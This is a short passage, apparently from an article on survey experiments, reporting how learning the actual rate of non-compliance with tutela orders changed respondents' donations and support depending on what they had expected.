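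Reactions depended on what people had expected. In the second experiment, among respondents who had estimated the rate of non-compliance at 30 percent or less, those who learned the actual figure donated about one point more than the control group's average of 4.2. In the third, learning the figure appeared to reduce support for the tutela among people who had expected better compliance, though the drop was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for respondents' characteristics. Support seemed to rise slightly among people who had expected worse compliance.

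The same figure can therefore increase the pressure for compliance and weaken confidence in the remedy, even among people who had all expected better. A single survey also can't show how people would react if courts or AI companies reported such figures every year.
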